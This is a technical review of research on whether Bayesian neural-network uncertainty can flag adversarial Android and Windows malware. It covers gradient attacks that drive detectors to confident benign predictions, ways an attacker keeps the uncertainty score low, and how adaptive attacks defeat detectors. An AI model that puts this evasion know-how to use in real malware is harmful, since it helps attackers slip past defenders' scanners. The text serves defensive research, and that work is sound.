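Programmers often replace very small probabilities with a fixed minimum, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. Li and colleagues do not mention using a minimum, but the loss is exactly what a minimum of 10⁻¹⁰ would give if the probability for every attacked app fell to that minimum.

The results for the temperature-scaled detectors confirm that the logarithm in the loss has base 2. DeepDrebin's loss with temperature scaling was 7.015. If the attacked apps all got about the same malware probability p, base 2 gives p = 2^(−7.015) = 0.0077. The Brier score, which is the average of (1 − p)², would then be 0.985, which matches the reported value. With natural logarithms, it would be 0.998. MultimodalNN's loss of 8.871 and Brier score of 0.996 are also consistent with base 2.

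The average loss also rules out exceptions, because it would have been 33.20 if just one of the 1,100 apps had received a malware probability of 1%. So the *averaged* prediction of the ten weight samples was practically zero for every app. The mutual information can't exceed the entropy of that prediction, so it was at most about 3.5 billionths of a bit, and no usable alarm threshold is below that.

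Temperature scaling avoids the floor, but it still labels every attacked app benign, and it uses only one network, so there is no disagreement to measure.

One of Li and colleagues' metrics, the average KL divergence from the averaged prediction, is mutual information, which is the right measure of disagreement. On 2,000 apps from a different malware collection, they found that this metric, entropy and the standard deviation of the predictions were closely related, so they used only entropy after that. They report none of the three for the attacked apps, so their conclusion about evasion rests on accuracy, loss and calibration error, and readers have to infer the absence of disagreement from the loss. Their conference slides support this inference, since they write there that attacked detectors return the incorrect label "with high confidence".

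### Mimicry leaves some uncertainty

The mimicry results are better for the method than the general conclusion suggests. DeepDrebin with variational inference still caught 69.9% of the altered apps and missed 30.1%. Its Brier score over all of them was 0.211. If p is the predicted probability that an app is malware, the missed apps had an average (1 − p)² of at most 0.211/0.301 = 0.70, the value it would take if the caught apps added nothing to the score. The average p for the missed apps was therefore at least 0.16.

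That is far above 10⁻¹⁰. If a typical missed app had a probability of 0.16, its predictive entropy would be 0.63 bits, which could easily be enough to flag it. The same calculation gives an average probability of at least 0.11 for dropout, 0.08 for the ordinary ensemble and 0.03 for a single network. Some of the missed apps may still have had confidently benign predictions, and the averages do not show whether the ten weight samples disagreed or all gave middling values. Even so, Li and colleagues have shown only that mimicry causes the detectors to make more mistakes, not that uncertainty fails to reveal those mistakes.

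Under mimicry attacks, variational inference did best and the weighted ensemble worst with DeepDrebin, but their positions were reversed with DeepDroid. Li and colleagues suggest that averaging several vulnerable networks can make a detector less robust.

### Where the two studies agree

Both studies use DREBIN features, label an app malicious if it has at least four antivirus detections, and average ten predictions. Doan and colleagues report AUCs for the uncertainty scores, while Li and colleagues report accuracy and loss.

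The two papers report matching results for dropout and variational inference under a strong gradient attack. Doan and colleagues found AUCs of 15% to 19% for mutual information under PGD, which means attacked apps usually produced less disagreement than benign ones. Predictions at the numerical floor would have the same effect. In either paper, the results for these two methods alone would suggest that Bayesian uncertainty does not reveal strong evasion attacks.

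The ensembles are harder to compare. The ensemble of Doan and colleagues fell from 75% at ε = 30 to 54% at ε = 90, so more changes left less disagreement. Li and colleagues' ensembles had practically no disagreement left. Both results could be part of the same decline, but the attacks differ too much to be sure.

How far each attack went is a more likely explanation for the papers' conflicting results than whether the attacks produced real apps or only feature vectors. Li and colleagues also produced real apps, and those apps completely fooled dropout and variational inference, whereas both methods had AUCs of 63% to 77% against the real apps in the later study. The networks still disagree when an attack stops near the decision boundary, but not when it continues until the averaged malware probability is below one in a billion.

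SVGD, which Li and colleagues did not test, is the only method in either study that detects a strong gradient attack well, so the optimistic conclusion about such attacks depends on it alone. Doan and colleagues claim only that a probabilistic detector is harder to attack than a single network, not that uncertainty alone is a strong defence.

### Later work

As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the SVGD experiment on malware, though some newer papers study similar problems. *Quantifiable Uncertainty* (2026) starts from the same idea, that evasive malware lands in sparse regions where an ordinary network can be more than 99% confident and wrong, but it builds a multi-agent retrieval system instead of a Bayesian network. *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (2025) uses an ensemble's uncertainty to separate right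 from wrong predictions on Windows files, but it addresses shifts in the data rather than deliberate evasion.

Older work outside malware gives some support to the claim that the approximation matters. *Bayesian Hypernetworks* (2017) used one network to generate the weights of another from random noise, which allows a more flexible posterior than separate normal distributions or dropout. As a one-step gradient attack grew stronger, mutual information rose steeply for these networks but not for dropout. This type of attack is weak, and the attacker estimated its direction from a single weight sample, so the result is little evidence of what would happen under PGD.

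The most direct check would be to train an SVGD version of DeepDrebin and run Li and colleagues' stronger attack on it. Li and colleagues have published their framework's code, and Doan and colleagues' version of SVGD requires no change to the network. If the averaged malware probability again fell to 10⁻¹⁰, the predictions sampled with SVGD would disagree no more than those sampled with dropout did.

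## Whether an attacker can keep the uncertainty low

An attacker who knows about the uncertainty score can try to keep it low, which is easy when the averaged prediction is confident. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction, so a file with an averaged malware probability below about 5.3% escapes an alarm threshold of 0.3 bits, however the ten predictions are spread. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 bits reduces this limit to about 0.56%. In both cases the attacker can ignore the score and keep pushing the averaged prediction towards "benign".

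The attacker can also keep the score low without confident predictions if all ten networks give the file the same malware probability, such as 0.4. Such a file would have high predictive entropy, so a defender might want to monitor both scores to catch it.

### Whether working malware can get there

Some inputs certainly get a confident benign prediction, since ordinary benign apps do. It is harder to tell whether malware can get the same prediction and still work.

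Suppose the training data clearly show that each of eight common strings makes an app less suspicious, so every network gives each string a weight of about −1. If an attacker adds all eight to a malicious app with a score of +2, the score drops to about −6, and the malware probability is about 0.0025 in every network. Real networks can respond to combinations of features, so their predictions may differ when malicious code appears together with these strings, but the training data don't guarantee this.

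The need for a working file limits the attacker's options, and the side-effect features that come with added code could make the networks disagree.

Side effects could also reduce disagreement. Doan and colleagues note that some Android attacks copy slices of code from benign apps. A copied slice includes its dependencies, so features that normally occur together are likely to be added together. In the earlier example, the attack would add both C and D, the combination on which the networks agree.

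An attacker can keep the uncertainty low against dropout, variational inference and ordinary ensembles. Under Li and colleagues' stronger attack, the reported losses for these methods imply near-certain benign predictions for real altered apps. Whether an attacker can do the same against SVGD remains an open question.

### Confident errors with low uncertainty

Researchers have searched directly for inputs that a classifier mislabels with low uncertainty, mostly using images. In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) looked for the smallest change that makes a classifier more than 95% confident in the wrong label without raising its uncertainty, measured as variance, above that of the original input. A Bayesian neural network's uncertainty can change abruptly between similar inputs, so they used a smoother Gaussian-process classifier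 to find the altered inputs and then tested them on Bayesian neural networks.

The search succeeded on spam data, pairs of handwritten digits and pairs of clothing items, although the confidence sometimes stopped just short of the target, at about 94.8%. Keeping the uncertainty low required only slightly larger changes. Adding the uncertainty condition raised the average size of the change from 0.029 to 0.030 for the digits 3 and 8, and from 0.006 to 0.008 for spam.

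Many of these inputs also fooled the Bayesian networks, often with high confidence and low variance. For comparison, Grosse and colleagues transferred inputs from a standard attack on an ordinary network. Those inputs fooled the Bayesian networks less often, and the networks' uncertainty was generally high when they were wrong.

This difference matters for the Android results, because Doan and colleagues may have created their adversarial apps by attacking a single ordinary network. High uncertainty about such apps is weak evidence that the classifier would also be uncertain about apps optimised against a Bayesian substitute.

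The study used only small tasks, and it presents the results for the Bayesian networks as histograms, without a detection rate. For spam, the attack changed numerical features rather than actual messages.

### A failed attack on dropout uncertainty

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors of adversarial images. One of them ran each image through a dropout network 30 times and flagged it if the predictions varied too much. The share of attacks it caught depended on the attacker:

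| Attack | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Two older, weaker attacks, handwritten digits | 96% |
| Stronger attack that ignores the detector, handwritten digits | 75% |
| Stronger attack that ignores the detector, photographs of objects | 95% |
| First attack aimed at the detector | 60% |

Carlini and Wagner investigated why their attack had failed and found that its objective was poorly suited to the search method. The last row is therefore not good evidence that dropout uncertainty offers decent protection against an adaptive attack. They changed their approach and report that they eventually defeated all ten detectors. Five of the detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

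They also classify attackers differently from the malware studies. They reserve "perfect knowledge" for an attacker who uses the detector's parameters to evade both the classifier and the detector. An attack that ignores the detector falls in their weakest category, "zero knowledge". Doan and colleagues assume an attacker with perfect knowledge in their threat model, but their malware tests come closest to "zero knowledge" in this classification.

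Carlini and Wagner also found that a detector can succeed because of a quirk in the data. Handwritten digits in the standard dataset almost always have black borders, and typical attacks brighten some border pixels. One detector relied on this difference and failed on photographs. Similarly, an attack on Android apps could be easy to detect if it adds strings that almost no real app contains, but the attacker could just as easily choose more common strings.

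### Better posteriors under attack

If dropout's poor approximation of the posterior were the only problem, a better approximation should solve it. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) tested this on images with four methods, including Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and function-space variational inference, which approximates a distribution over the functions that networks compute instead of over their weights.

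Half of each test set was clean and half was attacked. The detector discarded the most uncertain images first, and the researchers measured accuracy on the rest, averaged over all the shares of images that the detector could discard. This average is about 87.5% for a perfect detector, 50% for a random one, and 12.5% for one that discards every clean image before any attacked one. These percentages can't be compared with AUCs. In the table, "label" means an attack that tries only to cause a wrong label, and "both" means one that also tries to lower the uncertainty.

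| Method | Digits, label | Digits, both | Clothing, label | Clothing, both | Objects, label | Objects, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 63.2 | 60.2 | 47.7 | 41.3 | – | – |
| Dropout | 24.6 | 27.3 | 31.9 | 28.9 | 22.9 | 19.7 |
| Variational inference | 35.3 | 20.3 | 30.7 | 24.9 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| Function-space variational inference | 38.8 | 17.5 | 30.9 | 24.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 |

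Attacking the label alone causes most of the damage. Even when the attack ignored uncertainty, the networks were usually more certain about attacked images than about clean ones, except with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on digits. The entropy limit would lead us to expect this from an attack that continues after the label has changed.

Feng and colleagues conclude that all the methods fail, which is slightly too strong for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. It stayed above the random level on digits, and on clothing it did better than the other methods, though still worse than random. The quality of the posterior clearly matters, as Doan and colleagues suspected. But on both datasets, the attacks reduced the classification accuracy of the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network about as much as an ordinary network's. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network also had only about 100,000 weights, so its results may not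 carry over to bigger networks.

The attacks targeted predictive entropy, which is also the score used in the table. Mutual information would also be low for these images, but it might rank them somewhat differently.

Feng and colleagues did compare the two scores when they re-examined Smith and Gal's experiment with cats and dogs, in which only mutual information had done better than chance. They found three errors in the published code:

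- The network normalised each group of images using statistics from that group, so the detector could pick up differences between the groups instead of between individual images.
- A mistake in adding noise to the benign photographs removed most of their content. They all looked alike to the network, which was very certain about them, and this made the attacked photographs stand out.
- The attack converted the network's output to probabilities twice, which weakened it.

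With the errors corrected, detection was no better than random, and mutual information had no advantage over predictive entropy, so the original AUCs should no longer count as evidence that mutual information detects attacks. The correction does not affect the mathematical difference between the two scores or the separate experiment with blended digits.

### When averaging cancels the gradient

There is also a theoretical argument in favour of Bayesian networks. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, showed that averaging over the posterior can cancel the gradient that an attacker follows. The proof uses infinitely wide networks, which behave like Gaussian processes if the weights have independent normal priors. The average output at an input x then has the form

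f̄(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ),

where the xᵢ are the training inputs, K measures similarity, and the numbers aᵢ depend on the training data. In the simplest case, K is a function g of the product x·xᵢ, and the gradient is

∇f̄(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ g′(x·xᵢ) xᵢ.

The gradient is a weighted sum of training inputs. If those inputs all lie in a linear subspace, the gradient does too, and it gives the attacker no direction out of the subspace. Individual networks have gradients that lead out of it, but for any such network, another fits the data equally well and has the opposite gradient in those directions, so these components cancel when averaged.

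In the detector with features C and D, the two features always occur together in training, so the training apps lie in the subspace where they are equal. In some networks, adding only C makes an app look more benign than adding only D does, while in others the reverse is true. These differences cancel when the networks are averaged. But adding both features makes the app look more benign in every network and keeps it inside the subspace. Following the average therefore leads the attacker to add both, which evades this detector with no uncertainty.

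The theory rules out this kind of attack only if the network's loss is close to zero throughout the region the data come from. A detector that labels malware benign because it contains C and D doesn't meet this condition.

Bortolussi and colleagues also point out that the result requires the true posterior and covers only attacks that use gradients. They add that only the average gradient disappears, while the gradients of individual networks still vary, and that some attacks use only the gradient's sign, so a tiny gradient can be enough if its sign is still informative. Yes-or-no features present a further difficulty, because a gradient describes very small changes and the attacker has to switch a feature on completely.

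Their experiments seemed to support the theory. Under PGD, a network sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo resisted 86% of attacks on handwritten digits, compared with 33% for an ordinary network. Feng and colleagues dispute this kind of evidence, though not the theory. When they fixed errors in the code behind earlier results from this line of research, accuracy under PGD fell from 97.0% to 2.2%. The original attack had averaged the gradients of the separate networks' losses instead of using the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss, and numerical overflow had turned many gradients into zeros.

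Bortolussi and colleagues also found that Bayesian networks were more robust to an attack that doesn't need access to gradients. However, this attack estimates the gradient from small changes in the output, so it could also fail if the output is numerically flat.

Cancelled gradients may also be one reason for SVGD's high AUC against PGD on Android apps, because PGD would then make little progress even if it were possible to evade the classifier with low uncertainty.

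### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) tested variational Bayesian networks on unfamiliar images instead of altered familiar ones. Handwritten digits were the familiar images, and the notMNIST dataset supplied the unfamiliar ones. Making the networks falsely certain about unfamiliar images was harder than making them falsely uncertain, but a large enough change almost erased the difference in predictive entropy between the two groups. Feng and colleagues had found a similar weakness in their tests on unfamiliar images. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was again the most resistant method, but it still scored below chance.

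Newer detectors still tend to score best against large changes. *USAD* (2026) presents a statistical detector that uses uncertainty. Its detection score against the basic iterative attack rises from 0.196 at the smallest budget to 1.000 at the largest. This is a standard attack on the classifier, so the rise is little evidence of how well the detector would do against an attacker who uses a larger budget to avoid detection.

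For malware, the closest recent test is *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025). Its attacker knows the detector of adversarial files and tries to evade it along with the malware classifier. Against five of the systems, more than 90% of attacks succeeded with at most ten changed features, and the median attack needed only four. Three adversarially trained systems did better:

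| System | Successful attacks, up to 10 changes | Successful attacks, up to 50 changes |
|---|---|---|
| AT-MaxMA | 23.3% | 65.2% |
| PAD-SMA | 36.3% | 89.8% |
| AT-rFGSM | 51.4% | 92.0% |

These results on feature vectors show that an adaptive attack can defeat malware defences with very few changes, and that a defence that resists ten changes can lose most of that resistance by fifty. None of these systems is an SVGD detector that uses mutual information, and no study published by October 2026 appears to have tested such a detector against an adaptive attack.

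The image results make such a test necessary, but they are not enough to predict its outcome. Most of them involve dropout or variational inference, which also did badly under PGD on Android features. SVGD might do better, as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did, and the attacker has fewer options because the malware must still work. But even Doan and colleagues do not claim that uncertainty alone is a strong defence.

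### The test that SVGD still needs

An adaptive test would have to attack the SVGD detector itself, using the averaged prediction of its ten networks, rather than just reuse files designed to fool another model. The attack should aim for both a benign label and a low uncertainty score. An attacker with perfect knowledge could compute both exactly, because the ten networks stay fixed after training. With dropout, the attacker could not compute the exact values in advance, because dropout draws new random networks for every file.

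The main result should be the share of malicious files that are labeled benign and raise no alarm, at an alarm threshold the defender set beforehand using benign files. The researchers should report this share for a range of attack budgets, including very large ones. They should also repeat the training several times, since a different set of ten networks might miss different files.

Successful attacks on feature vectors would suggest that the defence may be vulnerable, but an attacker also has to produce working malware. The researchers would need to build the altered apps, confirm that they still do what the original malware did, and extract their features again. Side effects of the alterations might raise the uncertainty, in which case the need to produce a working app would be part of the defence.

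If the attack fails, the researchers have to show that the detector is the reason. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that gradients don't vanish, increasing the attack's budget to see whether it eventually succeeds, and separately attacking a few fixed networks from the posterior. A search that doesn't use gradients would be another useful check, especially for features that can only be on or off.

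## False alarms, changing software and what to do with a flagged file

The networks can disagree on a new game built on a library that appeared after training, or on ordinary malware from a new family, so a flag does not show that a file is adversarial. How useful the flag is depends on how many of these other files a defender sees for each attack.

### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Suppose a company scans 100,000 benign files and 10 adversarial ones a day, and the alarm catches 95% of attacks. The number of false flags depends on the alarm's false positive rate, or false-alarm rate:

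| False-alarm rate | False flags per day | True flags per day | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9.5 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9.5 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 9.5 | 90% |

At a false alarm rate of 1%, someone has to examine about 106 flagged files to find one attack. For half the flags to be right, the detector can raise only 9.5 false alarms a day, a rate of 0.0095%, or one benign file in about 10,500.

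The figure of 10 attacks is only an illustration, but false alarms are a bigger problem in detecting adversarial malware than in detecting malware in general. Nguyen and colleagues cite an estimate that benign files on a network outnumber malicious ones by about 80 to 1. At that ratio, a malware detector with the same 1% false alarm rate and 95% detection rate would be right in 54% of its alarms.

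A high AUC does not guarantee a low enough false-alarm rate, as the two extreme cases for an AUC of 97.3% showed. For a case in between, suppose the scores of benign and adversarial files follow two normal curves of equal width. With an AUC of 97.3%, their means are 2.73 standard deviations apart. A threshold that flags 1% of benign files then catches about two thirds of the attacks, but one that flags 0.0095% catches only 16%. With so few attacks caught, only 14% of the flagged files would be adversarial. Catching 95% of the attacks at this lower false-alarm rate would require an AUC of 99.993%.

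### Setting a threshold in advance

To set a threshold, the defender scores benign files that the classifier was not trained on. With a million such files and a target false-alarm rate of 0.0095%, the threshold is roughly the 95th-highest score.

Measuring a detection rate at a very low false-alarm rate takes a lot of data. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a reported detection rate is unlikely to be accurate if the size of the test set times the target false-alarm rate is below 100. For a target of 0.0095%, the test set needs more than a million files. The whole Android dataset of Doan and colleagues has about 135,000 benign apps, which would produce about 13 false alarms at this rate, and only some of those apps are test files. The dataset is therefore too small to show that the SVGD detector is accurate enough for the company in the example.

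Nguyen and colleagues also found that the earlier malware studies that explained how they chose the threshold had used the test files to do it. A defender can't do this, because the test files represent files that haven't arrived yet. For some models, the detection rate at a given false-alarm rate had a relative error of more than 30%.

Their own experiments set the threshold on validation data and then measured both rates on the test data. The larger experiment used SOREL-20M, a collection of Windows programs with about 2.8 million benign and 1.4 million malicious test files. They averaged the predictions of five feed-forward networks, and separately those of five gradient-boosted tree models (LightGBM), which combine many small decision trees. They then adjusted the average malware score ŷ for each file:

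ŷ_adj = ŷ + α₁ × mutual information + α₂ × expected entropy.

A search on the validation data chose α₁ and α₂ to catch as much malware as possible at the target false-alarm rate. As a safety margin, the search aimed for 0.9 times the target. These are the shares of malware detected:

| Target false-alarm rate | Networks, average only | Networks, adjusted | Trees, average only | Trees, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
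| 1% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 80.6% | 81.3% |
| 0.1% | 94.4% | 94.7% | 52.6% | 53.2% |
| 0.01% | 90.2% | 90.4% | 23.0% | 23.5% |
| 0.001% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 9.9% | 10.1% |

The paper's main result is that detection rose from 69% to 80% at a false-alarm rate of 0.001%. Nearly all of that gain comes from averaging five networks, and the uncertainty adjustment adds only about 0.2 percentage points. Even that addition isn't entirely clear, because the adjusted detector also raised 15 false alarms instead of 12 among the 2.8 million benign files.

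The adjustment did more to keep the tree models near their target false-alarm rate. At a target of 0.1%, it lowered the actual rate from 0.149% with the plain average to 0.109%. The researchers use a combined score, which is the detection rate minus the relative overshoot of the target. This score was 0.526 − 0.493 = 0.03 for the plain average and 0.532 − 0.088 = 0.44 for the adjusted version.

These results show that averaging networks helps most at very strict thresholds, and that a strict threshold can still catch most ordinary malware if the detector is good enough and the validation set is large. They don't test an alarm for adversarial malware, because the files were unaltered and the uncertainty only shifted a malware score that was already accurate.

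Rarity is also a problem when a defender uses uncertainty to find new malware families. The EMBER test data contain 363 files from unseen families among 200,000. If a threshold flagged all 363 and only 1% of the rest, about 15% of the flagged files would be from unseen families. A Bayesian logistic regression mostly failed to give the 363 files higher uncertainty, probably because the predictions of such simple models can't differ much from one another.

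### When the software changes

A threshold set using last year's benign files keeps its false-alarm rate only if this year's benign files score about the same. Software changes constantly, so an older detector may be uncertain about much of the new software.

Doan and colleagues tested an extreme case of changing software by training Bayesian networks on the original Drebin data, whose malware dates from 2010 to 2012, and applying them to about 1,000 malicious Android apps from 2022 and 2023. They report that uncertainty revealed the change, most clearly when measured by predictive entropy, but they show this in a plot without giving detection rates.

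All the newer apps were malware, so the test can't show whether the detector was uncertain about new malware specifically or about any new app. If benign apps from 2023 also get high uncertainty scores, a high score is still a good sign that the detector needs retraining, but it is weak evidence that a particular app is malware.

A defender who only wants to know when to retrain doesn't need to judge individual files or pick out an attack from thousands of benign ones. The average uncertainty of a week's files can reveal a gradual change even if no single file stands out. Detecting drift is therefore easier than detecting adversarial malware, and success at it is weak evidence that a method can detect attacks.

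Li and colleagues tested smaller changes. They trained their Android detectors on Drebin apps from before 2013 and tested them on 12,383 malicious and 340 benign apps that the VirusShare repository had collected in 2013. These are the accuracies of two of the detectors:

| Version | DeepDrebin, Drebin test apps | DeepDrebin, VirusShare | MultimodalNN, Drebin test apps | MultimodalNN, VirusShare |
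|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 99.3% | 64.0% | 99.2% | 69.0% |
| Dropout | 99.3% | 74.4% | 99.3% | 64.4% |
| Variational inference | 98.9% | 82.7% | 98.7% | 58.2% |
| Ensemble | 99.4% | 61.8% | 99.4% | 72.7% |

Variational inference was the best of these versions for DeepDrebin and the worst for MultimodalNN. Accuracy on familiar apps did not predict either result.

The researchers then removed the apps with high predictive entropy and measured accuracy on the rest. This helped little with the single networks, which had zero entropy for many apps, including some they misclassified. It worked better with DeepDrebin's dropout and variational versions, and ensembles improved the other three detectors somewhat, especially on apps with an entropy below 0.3.

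The VirusShare results also show that a false-alarm rate measured on familiar software need not hold elsewhere. Together, the single DeepDrebin network's ordinary and balanced accuracies imply that it labelled about 8% of the benign apps malicious, compared with 0.3% of those in Drebin's own test set. These are false malware labels, not uncertainty flags, and benign apps in a malware repository may be unusual. The test also has only 340 benign apps, so a single false alarm is already 0.3%, and it can't measure rates as low as a defender needs.

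In another experiment, Li and colleagues used 12,735 malicious and 116,993 benign apps from AndroZoo, training detectors on those from 2014 and testing them on those from each month of 2015 and 2016. Accuracy fell over time. Ensembles improved three of the four detectors for the first several months, but the advantage then shrank. MultimodalNN with variational inference held up best, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on malicious and benign apps) of about 80%.

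Predictions with high entropy were wrong much more often, so a defender would benefit from distrusting them. However, for nearly all the detectors, most apps had low entropy even as errors increased. Leaving out uncertain apps could also give a false sense of security. Doing so gave MultimodalNN with variational inference a high overall accuracy, but the remaining apps were mostly benign ones that it labelled correctly, and it still misclassified many of the remaining malicious ones.

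According to the paper's abstract, uncertainty helps achieve reliable detection under dataset shift, but the section on the monthly tests concludes that the detectors "cannot cope" effectively with change over time. Both statements fit the results if the first means only that high uncertainty is a useful warning, since a detector can still be wrong when its uncertainty is low.

### Conformal evaluation

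A raw score of 0.3 bits doesn't tell a defender how unusual a file is. *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* uses inductive conformal evaluation, a method from earlier work by Barbero and colleagues, to turn uncertainty into a rank among known files:

1. The defender sets aside some labelled files for calibration and trains the detector on the others.
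2. The detector computes an uncertainty score for every calibration file.
3. For a new file, the detector predicts a label and computes the same score.
4. The p-value is the share of calibration files from the predicted class that score at least as high as the new file.
5. If the p-value is below a threshold τ, the detector rejects its own prediction and leaves the decision to someone else.

For example, if the detector labels a file benign and 20 of 1,000 benign calibration files have an equal or higher score, the p-value is 0.02. With τ = 0.05, the detector rejects the prediction.

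As long as new benign files resemble the calibration files, the method rejects about a fraction τ of those that the detector labels benign. The false-alarm rate is therefore easy to choose, but a rate of 0.0095% again requires a very large calibration set. Within each predicted class, the p-value ranks files in the same order as the score. Conformal evaluation therefore amounts to setting a separate threshold on the score for each label, and it can't correct a score that ranks attacks below benign files.

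The study combined ten neural networks with LightGBM and used the networks' uncertainty as the score. It chose the threshold τ to balance the share of correct predictions that the detector accepts against the share of wrong predictions that it rejects. Both shares count equally, although correct predictions are far more common.

A simpler rule in the same study thresholds the calibrated probability but balances the same two shares, and as a result it rejects many correct predictions. On the EMBER test data, the combined detector made 1,496 errors in 310,000 predictions. The rule rejected 1,400 of these errors but also 27,478 correct predictions, so only about 5% of the rejected predictions were wrong. It rejected 11% of the correctly labelled benign files, which would be about 11,000 files a day for the company in the earlier example.

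Without a dataset shift, this simple rule also did better than thresholds on the ensemble's uncertainty. The rule accepted 96 errors, while the best threshold accepted 233, and no threshold accepted as many correct predictions as the rule.

The researchers then applied the EMBER detector to two other collections. BODMAS contains Windows files from August 2019 to September 2020, which are newer than EMBER's. Accuracy was still 99.2%, so a later date doesn't always mean a harmful shift. UCSB contains packed programs, whose contents are compressed or obfuscated to hide them from static analysis or to protect intellectual property. There, accuracy fell to 72.2%. (The paper gives the same number for the F1 score, but its precision and recall imply about 83%.)

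On UCSB, conformal evaluation accepted 22.8% of the wrong predictions when it used the probability as its score. It still accepted 16% when it used the ensemble's uncertainty instead.

Predictive entropy and expected entropy, not mutual information, worked best under this shift. Doan and colleagues also found that predictive entropy gave the clearest signal for the apps from 2022 and 2023. Unfamiliar files may often move all the networks' predictions towards 50% together, which would be another reason to monitor both predictive entropy and mutual information.

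### Responding to a flag

*Enhancing Decision-Making* lists several ways to handle an uncertain file, including quarantine, a sandbox (an isolated environment in which the file runs under observation) and review by an analyst. A defender can also use the file for retraining. The cost of a false alarm differs greatly between them:

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | What the score has to do |
|---|---|---|
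| Block the file | A user loses a working program | Keep false alarms extremely rare, even as software changes |
| Run it in a sandbox | Some machine time and a delay | Catch nearly all attacks, with a moderate number of false alarms |
| Send it to an analyst | Skilled working time | Put attacks among the highest-scoring files of the day |
| Label it and retrain | The price of a label that may be useful | Find files whose labels would change the networks |

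Blocking is the hardest response to a flagged file to justify. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the company would block 1,000 legitimate programs a day, many of them probably new releases that users have just installed. Temporary quarantine does less harm, but only if another check can release the file quickly.

A sandbox can handle far more false alarms. If a run takes five minutes, the company's 1,010 daily flags need about 84 hours of machine time a day, which four machines can provide. If the sandbox clears 99% of the benign files and confirms 90% of the attacks, about 10 benign and 8.6 adversarial files remain, so nearly half of the remaining alarms are real attacks. The uncertainty score is useful here despite its poor precision, because it reduces 100,000 files to about 1,000 before the slow sandbox check. A sandbox can still miss malware that recognises the artificial environment and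 stays inactive.

Analysts can't review 1,010 flagged files a day. At half an hour each, that would take 505 hours, the work of about 63 people. A team with time for 50 files would take the 50 with the highest scores, so the usefulness of the flags depends on how many of those 50 are attacks. Nguyen and colleagues found that their models' errors tended to have higher uncertainty, which supports this kind of ranking for ordinary errors. An attacker might try to fill the queue with harmless but unusual files. In the earlier image tests, making networks falsely uncertain was easier than making them falsely certain.

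Some newer systems send a file for human review when language-model agents disagree about it. In *Quantifiable Uncertainty* (2026), several copies of one language model examine code from the file alongside similar code from known malware, and each votes "malicious" or "benign". If the entropy of the votes is too high, the system returns "uncertain" and a person reviews the file.

The copies have the same weights and prompt, so their answers differ only because the model samples them at random. A split vote therefore shows that one model is undecided, not that different models fitting the same data disagree. The score is also coarse. Ten votes can produce only six entropy values, so a defender could set a false-alarm rate of 0.0095% only by luck. The paper reports that rejecting uncertain files raised accuracy against evasion by 4.2 percentage points, but accuracy on the remaining files can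 rise simply because the system no longer classifies the difficult ones.

Mutual information is best suited to choosing files for **retraining**, because it estimates how much a file's label would reduce uncertainty about the model's weights. If a flagged new game turns out to be benign, it is still a useful training example, and similar games may stop triggering the alarm. Choosing files by predictive entropy would also waste labels on ambiguous files like the backup tool and the spyware.

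Labels for flagged files have to come from a sandbox or an analyst, since an attack that evades one detector may also evade some of the antivirus products that usually supply labels. Labeling a random sample of unflagged files also helps, because malware that gets a confident benign prediction would otherwise never enter the training data with the right label, and the detector would keep missing it. After each retraining, the defender has to recalibrate the alarm threshold on recent benign files.

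## What the method costs compared with adversarial training

Doan and colleagues call their method "free" compared with adversarial training, which *REPLICANT* (2026) still describes as one of the few defences that have consistently held up in tests. Adversarial training needs attacks to learn from, and for malware the main difficulty is obtaining them.

### Adversarial training step by step

Li, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *PAD*, a paper with the same first author as the test of 24 Android detectors, write the objective as

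min over θ of E[ F(θ, x, y) + β · max over x′ of F(θ, x′, 1) ].

F is the loss of a network with weights θ, the label 1 means malicious, and x′ ranges over the vectors an attacker can reach from x. The second term applies only to malware, and β sets how much it counts. Each update of the weights takes four steps:

1. Draw a batch of training vectors.
2. Move each malicious vector a small step in the direction that raises the loss, keep it within the allowed limits, and repeat, for example ten times.
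3. Round the features to values that a file can have.
4. Compute the loss on the original and altered vectors, with the altered ones still labelled malicious, and update the weights.

The attack has to start again at every update, because a vector that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones.

Using real files would make the second step very slow. The feature mapping isn't differentiable, so the trainer would have to search through program transformations for every malicious file in every batch. Doan and colleagues found that the problem-space attack took so much computation that they generated only one set of apps for testing. The altered files may also break. Doan and colleagues cite an earlier set of Android transformations that made most of the malware crash, and *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* reports recurring problems getting the attack generators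 to run reliably. But that study also found that adding correctly labelled adversarial programs to the training data consistently lowered evasion rates, so even a fixed collection of attacked files helps.

Adversarial training on feature vectors avoids producing broken files, but finding the attacker's best change to binary features is NP-hard even for linear models. Training therefore uses whatever attacks a fast search can find. Li, Cui and colleagues cite a study in which a detector trained against four attack algorithms failed against attacks not used in training.

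Adversarial training can also lower accuracy on ordinary files. In the example with C and D, training on malware with both strings added would make the detector rely less on the library, which had been a useful clue about ordinary apps.

Retraining has a limit that no training method can remove. *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* (2017) splits the extra error caused by an attack into two parts:

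E_a(f\*) − E(f\*) = [E_a(f′) − E(f\*)] + [E_a(f\*) − E_a(f′)].

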